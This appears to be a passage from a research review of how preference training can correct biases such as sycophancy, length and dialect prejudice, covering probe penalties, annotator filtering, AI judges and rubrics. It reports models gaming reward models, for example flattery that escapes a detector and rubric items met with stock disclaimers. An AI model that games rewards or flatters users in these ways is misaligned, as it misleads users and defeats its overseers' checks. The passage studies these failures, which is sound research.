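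Shapira and colleagues cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) as evidence that such a penalty can work. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, on about 400 examples of sycophantic and other answers. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-N to choose comments on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N grew, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely under the ordinary reward but less closely under the penalized one.

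The probe's training examples included feedback on poems, so the test was close to its training data. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't fine-tune a model with the penalised reward or measure whether the comments became less useful. Shapira and colleagues think agreement is fairly easy to reduce with a reliable detector, and the harder question is whether a model can keep the other benefits of preference training.

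### Replacing one bias with another

Penalizing one trait can push training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized long answers by different amounts when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The largest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170 on average. But accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

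Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging and that training then exploited the reward model's preference for confident answers. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy, and some of the fall may have come from leaving out useful reasoning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar substitution when they used R-DPO at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, and 70% contained Markdown, a higher share than under DPO.

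Tests of the reward model can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward can succeed, cause another bias or overcorrect, depending on the base policy, even when every measurement on a fixed set of responses is identical. This is because training moves the model towards responses that may be rare in the fixed set. Developers therefore need to examine the trained model's own answers for several traits at once. None of the 30 earlier works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without causing another.

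### Dropping inconsistent annotators

The case for filtering out unreliable annotators is strongest when they lean the same way. In the earlier example, where 30% of annotators carelessly chose flattery every time, the accurate answer won 49% of comparisons. Without those annotators, it would win 70%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting annotators' responses that reflect no real preference, and they report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts.

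Errors are hard to tell apart from real disagreement. A filter that measures agreement with the majority would remove the whole minority in the earlier example, where 80% of annotators prefer short answers, 20% prefer long ones, and everyone follows their own preference 85% of the time. Asking people to judge the same pairs twice is fairer, because both groups would repeat their choices about 75% of the time.

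Even this test would misclassify some people. If a developer repeated 20 items, the most that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, and required at least 12 matching answers, about 5% of the people in this example would fail and 25% of people who chose at random would pass. The test would also remove people who are torn between two reasonable considerations, though Ghafouri and colleagues say these people's choices may still be useful.

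There is little evidence that filtering annotators improves trained models. Ferrara and colleagues tested a method that gives less weight to annotators whose choices the model fits worst. In a single training run on MultiPref, answers averaged 386 tokens, compared with 385 under DPO. Removing some annotators can't correct a bias that the rest share. In OpenAI's summarisation work, dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. However, *RE-PO* improved benchmark scores by weighting annotators.

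For a more direct test, researchers could remove annotators who contradict themselves, train a chatbot on the remaining comparisons, and compare it with one trained after removing the same number of annotators at random. They would also need to ask the excluded annotators how well each chatbot served them.

### Written principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which could avoid annotators' biases. People can read, debate and change a written principle such as "correct false claims politely", and it can rule out a behaviour that most annotators would reward. But a judge, usually an AI, still has to decide whether a response follows the principle.

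Papadatos and Freedman found weak evidence that AI feedback can be less sycophantic. Best-of-N with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty. Best-of-N with UltraRM, which was trained on both human and AI preferences, increased it. The two reward models also differed in size, so the source of the feedback may not explain the result. A chatbot trained with Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

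An AI judge also has biases of its own, which can come from pretraining. Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models asked to name the greatest thing ever. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the difference generally grew with model size. The researchers did not use these models as judges, but the result is a reason to doubt that a larger judge will be more neutral.

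*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an AI judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces only the noise, just as hiring more annotators does. Averaging scores from different judges would cancel their biases only if those biases were in different directions.

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for biases that nobody had named in advance. A language model rewrote wrong answers to give them some feature, such as novelty, and the researchers counted the feature as a bias if a judge then made more mistakes. Starting from seven known biases, the search identified 14 to 48 biases for each of seven open models. The rewritten answers raised the judges' average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. On a harder test built the same way, four of five stronger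 models did no better than guessing. The researchers counted any increase in errors, however small, so some of the biases may be due to chance.

Rubrics are meant to make judging more exact by giving the judge a checklist for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90% of the rubric's weight was on items that rewarded including something, such as a particular fact. Training made answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Some items rewarded advice to consult a doctor, and a model could satisfy them by adding a standard disclaimer.

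*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of a checklist at each training step to make the checklist harder to exploit. Leaving out 30–50% of the items worked best, and a stronger judge gave the resulting answers better scores on other benchmarks. This method can reduce reliance on any one item, but it can't add a rule that is missing from the checklist.

### Biases that are hard to name or detect

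The search by Lai and colleagues relied on questions with correct answers, in areas such as mathematics and programming. There is no answer key for which job a chatbot should suggest to a particular user, so researchers could not use a similar search to identify prejudiced suggestions. To find prejudice based on dialect, they would first have to think of comparing the suggestions given to writers of different dialects.

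AI judges may also share the prejudice they are supposed to catch. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred to continue text in standard English even when the user wrote in African American English. Its test started with text in the dialect rather than software translations, which avoids a weakness of the earlier reward model study. Judging responses side by side could make this worse, as it did in tests by Kondapally and colleagues.

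Once someone has named a covert bias, BA-DPO could in principle target it. For example, g could be 1 when the user writes in African American English and the response suggests a low-status job. Annotators would need to compare both kinds of suggestion, and software would need to recognise the dialect. The developer would also have to set a target, such as equal rates of low-status suggestions for both dialects. By default, BA-DPO and the penalty from Shapira and colleagues use the model's behaviour before preference training as the reference point. Much covert prejudice probably comes from pretraining, so this default would leave it in place.

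The detector can also add a bias. Haq and Saldías blame certain filters for removing African American English from pretraining data. If a developer used a similar filter to penalise rude responses, training could discourage the dialect.

Strong optimisation can also exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose a base policy flatters users half the time, flattering responses score 0.405 higher than plain ones, and a detector flags 90% of flattering responses and no plain ones. Subtracting 0.405 from the score of each flagged response works well at β = 1, where flattery rises only to 51%. At β = 10 it rises to 87%, because training favours the flattery that the detector misses. Even an unlimited penalty on flagged responses would leave flattery at 85%. Retraining the detector on the model's new answers would help only if someone identified the flattery it had missed.
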